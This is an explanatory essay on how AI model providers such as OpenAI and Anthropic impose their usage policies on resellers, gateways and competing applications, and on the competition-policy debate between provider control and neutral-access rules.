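# How AI Model Providers Enforce Safety Policies on Resellers and Rival Platforms

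## How AI models reach users through other companies

Large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, reach the public in two ways. The company that developed the model, called the model provider, runs its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also sells other companies access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. These companies are the provider's downstream customers. Some build products on the model, such as a legal research tool or a coding assistant, while others are resellers, which pass the access on to someone else. All of them accept the provider's rules on what people may do with the model. The provider enforces those rules and, increasingly, also competes with these companies.

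### One request and its contracts

Suppose a programmer asks a coding application to repair a faulty function. The application adds instructions and some surrounding code, then sends the request to a model. It can send the request directly to the model's provider or through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, which sells several companies' models along with computing power. It can also use a gateway, a service that routes requests to many providers' models from a single account. The answer returns by the same route.

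The programmer usually has a contract only with the application's maker, which holds the programmer's email address and payment details and can close the account.

An application maker that buys access directly has a contract with the provider. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may use Claude to power products for its own users and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic knows the customer but has no direct dealings with those users. OpenAI partly addresses the same problem by asking applications to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. If one user keeps asking about nerve agents, OpenAI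 can tell that the requests come from the same user, but only the application's maker knows that user's name. Either company can stop the user. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and without it OpenAI can act only on the customer's whole account.

Customers who buy a model through a cloud platform are bound by the platform's contract as well as the model provider's. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers buying Claude through Google's Vertex required them to follow Anthropic's usage policy and help verify their identity, just as if they had bought directly. An older set of Anthropic's terms for customers of Amazon's Bedrock has much the same restrictions. Google and Amazon are unusual resellers, though, because both have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Google also develops its own model, Gemini.

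A provider sees even less of its users when they come through a gateway. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an account of the Chinese reseller trade, explains that many users share the gateway's one key (the password that identifies a paying account), so OpenAI sees a single caller. The gateway can cut off one person, but unless it passes on identifiers, the provider can only cut off the whole gateway. The provider's rules may still apply to the gateway's users. *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B*, a page on Vercel's gateway for one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models, states that Vercel will bill customers and that OpenAI's terms govern their use.

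### How a usage policy travels down the chain

A usage policy lists what a provider's models may and may not be used for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibits weapons development, child sexual abuse material, the promotion of suicide, malicious hacking and fraud, among many other things. It also bars customers from letting a model take high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit or medicine without human review.

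Some of this conduct is illegal anyway, but where it is legal, the policy binds people only because they, or a company they buy from, signed a contract. Anthropic writes its policy into its commercial terms and applies it to the "Customer and its Users". OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 requires customers not to break OpenAI's policies or permit their end users to break them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require API customers to ensure that their end users follow the technical documentation. Because those end users have promised OpenAI nothing, the application's maker has to write matching rules into its own terms, or at least enforce them. Some platforms pass on the provider's policy itself. The data company Databricks, for example, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) among its manuals.

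If a third party sues over a use of Claude that broke the usage policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment, even if one of the customer's users was at fault. OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause. These clauses give application companies a financial reason to monitor their users, in addition to the risk of losing access to the model.

### The tools of enforcement

Providers can check customers before granting access, monitor them afterwards, and cut them off. OpenAI has changed how much it checks in advance more than once. In its early years it reviewed applications before they launched. By November 2022 it had dropped even the requirement to register them, and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It has since brought back some advance checks. In April 2025 it introduced identity verification for organisations using its API, which a consultant interviewed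 for IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared to the "know your customer" rules against money laundering. Since November 2026 gateways and similar services have needed OpenAI's approval before they can offer its models.

For the monitoring stage, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the escalating responses that the company introduced with GPT-5. Software sorts each request by risk, with dangerous biology and chemistry as the main concern. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's safety identifier, which it currently cannot unblock. An organisation whose traffic repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets error messages and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses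 access to the model.

For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation that does not label its users with identifiers. If the organisation does label them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Labelling is nominally optional, but an application with a million customers has a strong reason to adopt it, because without it a handful of users could cause all of them to lose access.

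Behind these technical steps stand the contracts, and they give the provider wide discretion. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any user is breaking the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the losses that follow. It may also end the contract for no stated reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was a little more graduated. OpenAI could ask the customer to remove an offending user, and step in itself if the customer was slow, but it too could suspend the customer outright for a violation. (The version in force by October 2026 dates from January 1 of that year, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive of companies' contracts.)

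A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI itself and then go to arbitration. Both companies' terms generally exclude lost profits and cap damages at twelve months of fees, so a business that depends on one model could lose far more from a wrongful suspension than it could recover.

### Clauses that protect the public and clauses that protect the business

The same contracts also restrict competition and resale. Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service" or to train competing models, and they may not "resell the Services except as expressly approved by Anthropic". OpenAI's current policy bars customers from using its models or their outputs to train "models that are intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own models or services. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes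 a Google clause that bars developers from using its services to "develop models that compete with the Services".

Anthropic's clause is the broadest of the three. OpenAI's and Google's cover only models, so a company could sell a coding assistant that competes directly with OpenAI's without breaching either clause, as long as it did not use the purchased model to train a replacement. Anthropic's also covers products. Read literally, it would put an existing coding company in breach once Anthropic released its own coding product, even if the company had changed nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the same document's permission to power other companies' products with Claude, and in practice Anthropic decides which provision applies. Brookings concludes that all the major providers have an explicit policy allowing them to disconnect competing applications. That seems right for Anthropic,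 but the clauses it quotes from OpenAI and Google do not go that far.

Companies can usually resell access to an AI model only with the provider's permission. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts, or to trade API keys. But OpenAI does sell through many companies it has chosen. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced a network of partners to build, sell and deliver its products. A September 2026 agreement with the GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, lets public bodies buy from OpenAI directly, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces.

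A ban on weapons development protects the public without putting rivals at a disadvantage, while a ban on competing products protects the provider's sales. Several rules serve both purposes. OpenAI says it restricts training on its outputs because a copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, and the restriction also keeps rivals from copying an expensive model cheaply. Control over resale helps a provider find out who is using its models. It also protects the provider's prices, since some unofficial resellers use pools of accounts to charge between 5% and 30% of the official rate, according to Huxiu. Regional limits are harder to classify. Anthropic bars the use of Claude in places it does not support, and it updated that rule on November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

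The contracts do little to separate the two purposes. Anthropic's usage policy and its ban on competing products both come under the heading "Trust and Safety; Restrictions", and Anthropic can suspend access immediately if it suspects a breach of either. OpenAI includes its restriction on training substitutes in the usage policy itself, a few paragraphs below the rules on child safety. An outsider who learns only that a customer lost access for "violating the terms" cannot tell which kind of rule was involved.

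### When the supplier is also a rival

In a supply chain, economists call the firm that makes an input upstream and the firm that turns it into a finished product downstream. In coding tools, Anthropic and OpenAI are upstream. Cursor and Windsurf, two applications that help programmers write software, started out downstream, and Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models. Both suppliers then moved downstream with coding tools of their own. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI has Codex. Economists call this vertical integration, which means that one firm works at two levels of a supply chain.

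That is not improper in itself. The people who train a model may well know best how to build a coding tool around it. Brookings worries about the conflict of interest but thinks banning providers from selling applications would make no sense. Customers have liked the result. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights that Brookings cites.

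The worry is foreclosure, which means denying a rival an input it needs to compete, or making that input worse. A provider could refuse to sell, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf in 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. It could also raise the price, or keep the price the same and lower the quality through slower answers, tighter request limits, or delayed features. In *AI Neutrality*, a proposal for regulation from Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) compare refusing to sell to a kill switch and lowering quality to a knob that is harder to detect. They accept that a provider sometimes has good reason to use either, for instance against criminals or spammers. Much of the difficulty is that users experience a delay for a safety check the same way as one meant to annoy a competitor's users.

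A provider can have an incentive to favour a customer it doesn't own. OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups.

How much harm foreclosure could do depends on how many other suppliers a customer can turn to. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Shares change quickly, and OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, but the market has stayed concentrated, with these three companies now taking 88% of the spending. Ramzanali and Rajan put this market at $37 billion in 2025. That is probably too high for model access alone, since the figure comes from a Menlo report on all enterprise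 spending on generative AI.

Anthropic's monitoring might detect a run of dangerous requests coming through Cursor. Anthropic wrote the rule, judges whether Cursor has broken it, and would probably gain some of Cursor's users for Claude Code if Cursor stopped working. Can Anthropic see enough to treat Cursor as it would treat a customer that doesn't compete with it, and will it want to? If a law required Anthropic to keep supplying Cursor, how would that affect its power to stop those requests, and who would be responsible for the harm if it didn't stop them?

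## The case for leaving control with the model provider

On one view, Anthropic should decide whether to keep supplying Cursor, and on what terms, even though the two companies compete. US law already tends to support this, since it leaves most firms free to choose their customers. The safety argument, which doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's motives, is that the maker of a model understands its dangers best and sees the widest range of misuse, and that many safeguards stop working if a reseller neglects them.

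### What a provider knows and can do

A provider tests its model before anyone else can buy it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under the company's own risk framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, which calls for stronger safeguards.

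A gateway could hardly learn all this on its own before adding such a model. OpenAI can set its terms of access to suit the particular danger, and it already vets customers individually for some security work. Applicants to its *Trusted Access for Cyber* program describe the defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risk and the intended use before granting access.

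Misuse can also be hard to recognise from inside one company. Someone who asks a coding application for one part of an attack and a chatbot for another may look harmless to each company, but the model provider behind both products receives both requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly says that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together, and that bad actors sometimes coordinate across accounts.

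A provider that spots a tactic can respond across all its customers at once. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The company's policy already banned this, but in several places, so it wrote a single section on deceptive campaigns. That section has applied to every customer since November 12, whereas Cursor could have made the same change only for its own users.

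The provider doesn't see everything, though. Some business customers buy access on the condition that OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or answers, and OpenAI's safety systems for them have judged each interaction separately. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any misuse the system finds, so they still need the customer's help to use that information.

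Model providers also need resellers' help with safeguards. Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and the model keeps that training on any platform, but other protections depend on software and people outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model training. Some of these protections work only if the reseller cooperates. For example, a user whose safety identifier OpenAI has blocked can regain access if the reseller lets them register again with a new email address. OpenAI warns developers about this and tells them to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

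### OpenAI's approval rule for gateways

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a usage policy that took effect on November 20. It requires anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models, to get OpenAI's review and approval first. It exempts applications that merely build a model into their own features.

The accompanying announcement, "Broad access through consistent standards", listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page, names model routers and AI gateways as examples and adds duties that the policy doesn't spell out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and align their enforcement with one another. Huxiu takes the last duty to mean that if one gateway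 bans a user, the others must refuse that user too. That would be a powerful safeguard against people who move from service to service, but it would also make a mistaken ban much more serious, because the user couldn't get OpenAI's models anywhere else.

A legal research tool that uses GPT to summarise cases therefore does not need approval, but a company that sells customers raw calls to GPT does. The distinction makes some sense because the legal tool can narrow what people do with the model through its instructions and design, while a gateway passes on more or less whatever its users send. The exemption covers only the approval requirement, so the legal tool still has to follow the rest of the usage policy. The policy exempts an application only if integration is the *sole* reason it might need approval, so some cases will be harder to decide. For example, a coding application that lets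 users choose a model and type anything they like is already close to being a gateway.

The rule will be hardest on services that use anonymity as a selling point, and a defender of provider control would say this is intended. In May 2026, Justin Sun, who founded the Tron blockchain, launched b.ai, a gateway with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. By early July it had more than two million users. Huxiu argues that b.ai can't investigate violations by people it has chosen not to identify, and will have to rebuild its service or give up OpenAI's models.

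OpenAI has put some limits on its discretion. It has promised to enforce its policy consistently and proportionately, based on documented conduct and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if the restricted company changes its behaviour or safeguards enough to address the original concern. But, as Huxiu points out, OpenAI hasn't explained how this will work in practice. The policy has no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. It is also unclear from the policy whether a gateway that never got approval can use OpenAI's appeals process.

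### Anthropic's limits by region and ownership

Anthropic restricts who may use Claude by location and, since September 2025, by ownership. It already refused customers in certain countries, but a Chinese company could get around this by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* closed that route to any business subject to control from a place where Claude is not available. This includes businesses more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore software firm majority-owned by a Beijing group would lose access, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and no other major US AI company had made such a change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

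Anthropic's main reason was that governments can compel companies under their control to hand over data or assist them, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* explains. This helps justify a rule based on ownership, which can otherwise look unfair to a firm that has done nothing wrong. The Singapore firm may sincerely promise to follow the usage policy, but that promise offers little protection if the law in its parent's country overrides it.

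Anthropic also gave a reason less related to security in the ordinary sense. It warned that such companies could advance their own AI through distillation, which here means training their models on Claude's outputs, and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies, Anthropic among them. Anthropic may well be right that the security of democracies depends partly on who leads in AI, but by that reasoning almost any restriction on a Chinese competitor counts as a safety measure.

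The version of Anthropic's policy in force since November 12, 2026 applies to anyone incorporated or based in an unsupported region, and to any business controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic describes this version as a clarification.

A rule like this has to apply throughout the supply chain, because otherwise a barred company could buy from a reseller. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) therefore covers the customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers. But someone still has to find out who owns the customer, and a reseller that doesn't check will be cheaper and quicker to deal with than one that does.

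### Why suppliers set standards for resellers

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary retail for decades. They use the term "vertical restraints" for the conditions a supplier imposes on the firms that sell its goods. In *Why Should Manufacturers Want Fair Trade?* (1960), Lester Telser asked why some manufacturers forbade shops to sell below a minimum price, when lower prices would presumably increase sales. He answered that some products need a service before the sale, such as a demonstration. A shopper can watch the demonstration in a shop that pays trained staff, then buy from a discounter that doesn't. The discounter free-rides on the first shop's spending, and eventually no shop finds demonstrations worth the cost. A minimum price prevents the discount, so shops have to compete on service.

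Later economists applied the same idea to reputation. The American brewer Coors didn't pasteurise its beer, so distributors and shops had to keep it cold. A shop that cut back on refrigeration kept all the money it saved, but a customer who opened a stale can was likely to blame Coors. A gateway is in a similar position. If it saves money by skipping its checks, and someone uses GPT through it to write malicious software, the headlines will be about OpenAI. The same problem applies to quality. An audit of unauthorised resellers found that some appeared to supply a different model from the one they advertised.

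Suppose two gateways, Careful and Cheap, each have 1,000 users and pay the provider 10 per user each month. Careful spends another 2 per user on screening and charges 12, while Cheap doesn't screen and charges 10. Ten users at each gateway intend harm, and each of them causes 500 in damage a month, which averages 5 per user. The provider bears 3 of that 5 through lawsuits and lost business, outsiders bear the other 2, and the gateways bear none.

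Honest users get the same answers from either gateway, so many of them move to Cheap to save 2 a month. The ten people Careful bans also move there and continue their abuse. Careful therefore spends up to 2,000 a month on screening, but the total damage stays at 10,000 a month. It will probably stop screening before it runs out of customers.

If the provider requires both gateways to screen, and cuts off any that won't, both have to charge 12. Honest users then have no reason to switch, and offenders have no unscreened gateway to move to. Assuming, generously, that screening catches every offender, it costs 4,000 a month and prevents 10,000 in damage, 6,000 of which would have fallen on the provider. The provider could cover the cost of screening by lowering its own price by 2 per user and still be about 2,000 better off.

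The indemnities in the providers' contracts are supposed to fix this by making the customer pay for damage its users cause. They help with large customers, but a small gateway may not have the money to pay a serious claim. An indemnity against lawsuits also doesn't restore the provider's reputation.

A written standard isn't enough either, because a gateway can agree to screen and then not do it. Benjamin Klein and Kevin Murphy, in *Vertical Restraints as Contract Enforcement Mechanisms* (1988), argued that Telser's minimum price has the same weakness, because a shop can collect the higher margin and still skip the demonstration. In their account, the supplier has to monitor its dealers and be able to drop them, and the dealers have to earn enough from the relationship to fear losing it.

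Huxiu criticizes OpenAI's rule, suggesting that approval could protect established gateways such as OpenRouter from competition. OpenRouter offers more than 300 models through one interface and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit. By Klein and Murphy's reasoning, this protection is useful because a gateway with a profitable business will work hard to keep its approval, while a seller who can quickly reopen under another name has little to lose. But users would pay more if the protected gateways then raised their fees.

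### The harm a provider does not pay for

In the example, the provider demanded screening because it bore 3 of the 5 in damage. If it bears only 1 and outsiders bear 4, it saves 2,000 a month from screening that costs 4,000. If the provider has to cover that cost, or expects to lose as much in sales when the gateways raise their prices, it will prefer to leave both gateways unscreened, even though screening would prevent 10,000 in damage. A provider left to itself chooses the level of safety that is best for its own finances, and there is no reason to expect that level to be high enough for everyone else.

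The gap could be especially wide for the worst harms. The victims of a cyberattack on a hospital never bought anything from the provider, and may never learn which model the attackers used. Even if they find out, a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to account for damage beyond that amount.

Supporters of provider control can accept this objection and still hold their position. A provider that counts 1 out of 5 is still a better guardian than a gateway that counts nothing, and forcing it to supply gateways it distrusts would leave the decision with the party that cares least. The objection supports setting an outside minimum standard for the provider, but gives no reason to stop the provider from exceeding it. This reply seems right, but those who make it concede that the provider's own judgment isn't sufficient.

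### Approval and multi-homing

The other objection is that approval gives the provider power over its competitors. OpenAI competes with many of the businesses it supplies, whereas Telser's manufacturer didn't own a shop. It wanted good service and low margins from every retailer, and had nothing to gain by ruining one of them.

Gateways make it easy to use several providers' models at once, which economists call multi-homing. A developer with an OpenRouter account can move from GPT to Claude by changing a line or two of code, so a provider that treats its customers badly will quickly lose them. A provider that refuses or delays approval for gateways makes switching harder, which weakens one of the main checks on its own behaviour. The power to approve gateways also lets a provider influence how its competitors' models reach the public, since a gateway that fears losing GPT may hesitate to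 promote a cheaper alternative.

Lesser penalties raise the same problem, since Anthropic reserves the right to "throttle" a customer it suspects of a violation. The same document says that Anthropic restricts how people use Claude and doesn't categorically exclude any line of business. But that assurance is about the usage policy, and the ban on competing products is in a different contract.

Supporters reply first that a provider loses sales when it refuses a good gateway. Huxiu argues that most users of a banned gateway wouldn't buy from OpenAI directly, but would easily switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model on the same gateway. At the end of 2025 OpenAI trailed Anthropic in sales of model access to businesses, so it had a commercial reason not to turn customers away needlessly.

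Another part of the reply is the exemption for applications. A company that makes a coding tool can open accounts directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and switch between them in its own software, without needing approval as a gateway. It has to manage three contracts and bills and adapt its code to three interfaces, which a large company can do easily but a student with a side project perhaps can't. OpenAI's rule therefore makes multi-homing more laborious for small developers but doesn't prevent it.

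This argument is more convincing if users easily give up a particular model. If they regard GPT and Claude as interchangeable, a provider that abuses its approval power mostly hurts itself. But some programmers chose Cursor largely because it offered Claude, and if Anthropic withdrew Claude from Cursor, many of them might switch to Claude Code.

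## The case for requiring neutral access

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to stop providers such as Anthropic from winning users by cutting off a rival. They call model providers gatekeepers because a company that builds on a leading model can succeed or fail depending on its access. They propose a neutrality rule under which providers could still sell applications but would have to treat similar customers alike, including their competitors. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies shouldn't favour some internet traffic over the rest.

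### How an unused power can do harm

A provider can discourage competition without cutting anyone off. Suppose a coding startup needs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $60 million. The average return is $12 million, so the investment is worth making. But suppose investors think that any startup successful enough to compete with its model provider has a one-in-four chance of losing access and becoming worthless. The average return falls to $9 million, less than the startup needs, so nobody invests.

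Venture capitalists call a market like this a "kill zone". Narechania and Sitaraman applied the idea to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two years before the Vanderbilt proposal. They worried as much about a model's owner copying applications as about it refusing access, since few people will fund a new application if the owner can see it succeed and then copy it.

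The kill zone may be spreading. Ramzanali returned to the subject in May with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes OpenAI buying companies in coding, personal finance and health technology. SpaceX, which owns the model provider xAI, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Ramzanali and Wheeler expect that xAI and Cursor would then have reason to favour each other.

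So far, though, fear of the providers hasn't stopped people from founding AI companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten startups in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, were built around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They cite this as evidence of dependence, but it also shows that many founders accepted the risk. Any deterrent effect is probably concentrated in areas like coding, where the providers already sell their own products. The effect is hard to measure because startups that never found an investor don't appear in the figures.

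### Serial monopoly

Some investors and economists doubt that any of this will last, because no provider stays ahead for long. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another enjoys the benefits of a monopoly for a few months after each major release.

A few months without the best model can ruin a firm that depends on it. If the best coding model comes out in March and its provider withholds it from Cursor, Cursor's users may have moved to the provider's own tool by the time a rival catches up in September. Ramzanali and Rajan add that small leads compound when technology moves fast. One provider might also keep the lead permanently if models become better than people at improving models.

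They suggest that a serial monopoly could be even worse for application developers than an ordinary one, which is hard to accept as a general claim. Unlike a permanent monopolist, a provider that expects to lose its lead will need its customers' goodwill later. But a short lead also gives the provider reason to act quickly if the users it wins during that time will stay. The argument is therefore strongest for products that people are slow to leave.

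### The core duty

The proposal ends with a sample statute. Its main clause bars a provider from "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers". Ramzanali and Rajan modelled the clause on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which imposes a similar duty on telephone companies.

The duty covers charges, including discounts and free trials. It also covers access, speed, rate limits, reliability and the versions of a model that each customer can use. These additional terms are meant to prevent a provider from giving some customers worse service. For example, Anthropic would need a good reason to give Claude Code a new model at launch but make Cursor wait a month for it.

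The statute bars a provider from giving special treatment to customers it owns, customers it has invested in, customers that have invested in it, and its partners. For example, OpenAI could keep its stake in Harvey but couldn't give Harvey faster answers than other legal startups on account of that stake.

A neutral access rule is hardest to apply to price. Anthropic can charge Claude Code any amount for using Claude, because the money never leaves the company. If it doubled the price for everyone, the increase would hurt Cursor but not Claude Code, even though both formally received the same terms. The sample statute has no way to handle this. Narechania and Sitaraman note that lawmakers have sometimes combined nondiscrimination rules with regulated prices, but Ramzanali and Rajan don't propose that.

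The statute also has no size threshold. It applies to anyone who offers a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) across state lines, so a new company with a dozen customers would have the same duties as Google. An earlier bill in Congress, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have covered only platforms that regulators had designated. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule covers the whole sector, which avoids disputes over designation but burdens small providers that have little power to abuse.

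### Specific bans and public policies

Five bans accompany the general duty. A provider may not:

- bundle access to a model with a product that isn't needed to supply it
- favour its affiliates when computing power is scarce
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- use private business information from a customer's application to compete with that application
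- make access conditional on any of these practices

The ban on charges for using several models protects multi-homing. The ban on bundles seems too broad. It is meant to stop providers from forcing unwanted products on customers, but as written it would also prohibit optional packages that customers like.

Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on denying service and on service quality, including who gets priority. OpenAI, whose usage policy has no criteria for approving a gateway, would presumably have to write some. But the statute doesn't require providers to publish individual decisions, so outsiders might still not learn why a particular customer lost access.

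### Equal treatment or separate companies

Narechania and Sitaraman think that separating a company's businesses is a more effective way to stop it from favouring its own products than nondiscrimination rules are. Congress took this approach in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in. It is much easier for a regulator to find out whether a provider owns a coding tool than whether that tool gets slightly faster answers than its rivals do, and the rivals may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

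Even so, they suggest separation mainly for cloud computing, and list models among the places where equal-access rules could apply. Separation would lose the benefits of integration, and Ramzanali and Wheeler don't ask for it. Separation also wouldn't stop a provider with no applications of its own from favouring some customers over others, whereas equal-access rules would.

All four writers want rules in place before the harm occurs. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that antitrust cases take years, and that American courts have made them difficult to win. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against internet companies that had complained AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Court held that because AT&T had no duty to supply them at wholesale, it had no duty to offer terms on which they could compete. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that an industry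 becomes harder to regulate as it gains political power.

### What neutrality would mean for safety

Ramzanali and Rajan make their case on grounds of innovation, but a neutrality rule could also make safety decisions easier to trust. Today, if Anthropic suspended Cursor because its users kept trying to write malicious software, Cursor's customers could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would have done the same if it didn't sell Claude Code. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a similar problem with technical arguments for integration, which a company can offer sincerely or use as cover for its commercial interests.

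Under a neutrality rule, Anthropic would need to be able to show that it suspends other customers for the same conduct and holds Claude Code to the same standard. If it could, its suspension of Cursor would be good evidence that Cursor had a real problem. When a provider is free to relax a rule for partners and tighten it for rivals, outsiders can learn much less from a suspension, even if the provider is honest.

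Customers might also cooperate more with checks for misuse. To look for misuse, a provider has to examine its customers' traffic, which also reveals the features their users like best. Cursor has good reason to share as little as possible with a company that could copy those features. The ban on using customers' private information to compete would weaken that reason if Cursor expected it to be enforced.

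Equal treatment can still be lax, though, since a provider that ignored everyone's misuse would be neutral. Fear of a discrimination suit could also make a provider slow to suspend a dangerous rival, and it might then become more lenient with everyone else to stay consistent.

### Customers who differ in risk

The sample statute doesn't define "similarly situated", and the term is hard to apply when customers pose different risks. For example, two coding applications might buy the same amount of access to Claude, but one checks its users' identities and the other accepts anonymous accounts. The second application's developer can argue that it buys the same service and deserves the same terms. Anthropic can answer that anonymous users are more dangerous, so the second application should have lower limits.

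Anthropic would probably be right, but the same reasoning favours its own product. It knows Claude Code's users better than Cursor's, so even a sincere assessment of risk could lead it to give Claude Code the best terms.

Advocates of neutrality can answer that the statute forbids only *unreasonable* discrimination and has exceptions, including for fraud and security threats. It also allows different levels of service. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that a provider could offer several tiers but couldn't discriminate among the customers within each one. Anthropic could offer higher limits to any application that verifies its users, and Cursor could qualify by doing so. It would then be enough to check whether each company had met a published condition, without deciding whether two companies were alike in general.

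Older law offers some support for this. In *Deplatforming*, a 2023 history of how American transport, communications, energy and banking companies have excluded customers, Sitaraman found that the duty to serve was never absolute. Nineteenth-century courts required innkeepers to accept all comers but let them turn away thieves and belligerent guests. Regulated industries have since used general rules, advance notice and opportunities to challenge an exclusion. But it is harder for a provider to judge whether an application's safeguards are good enough than it was for an innkeeper to recognise a belligerent guest.

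Tiers also let the provider set the conditions. If Anthropic reserved its highest limits for applications whose users had Anthropic accounts, Claude Code would qualify easily, but Cursor would have to get its customers to open accounts with a competitor. Someone other than Anthropic would have to decide whether safety required that condition. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who that would be, but they mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC and a possible new digital regulator, and would consider letting states and private companies sue.

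### Progress in legislatures

Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer an act of Congress. They think the FTC could write a neutrality rule under its existing powers, but they expect companies to challenge it in court. They have little faith in voluntary promises. States could also act within their borders, as California did on net neutrality in 2018.

No legislature seems to have taken up their text. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler still described neutrality as something Congress and the states could enact. They also noted that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI. That act bars large platforms from favouring their own products.

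The closest American bill was California's SB 1074, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on March 18. It would have stopped the largest digital platforms from favouring their own products, and Y Combinator co-sponsored it, according to Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026). The bill applied to platforms with a market value above $1 trillion and at least 100 million monthly US users, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* explains. Google fits that description better than Anthropic or OpenAI did, neither of which had publicly traded shares at the time. It is also unclear whether selling access to a model would have counted as running a platform.

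A California Senate committee split 3–3 on the bill on April 20, which halted it, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). After a multi-year study, the state's law revision commission had already declined to endorse a sweeping ban on self-preferencing, according to *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration* by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that also testified at the hearing.

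Congress has paid more attention to disclosure and catastrophic risk than to access. In March, three House members introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which concerns how companies build, train and deploy their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

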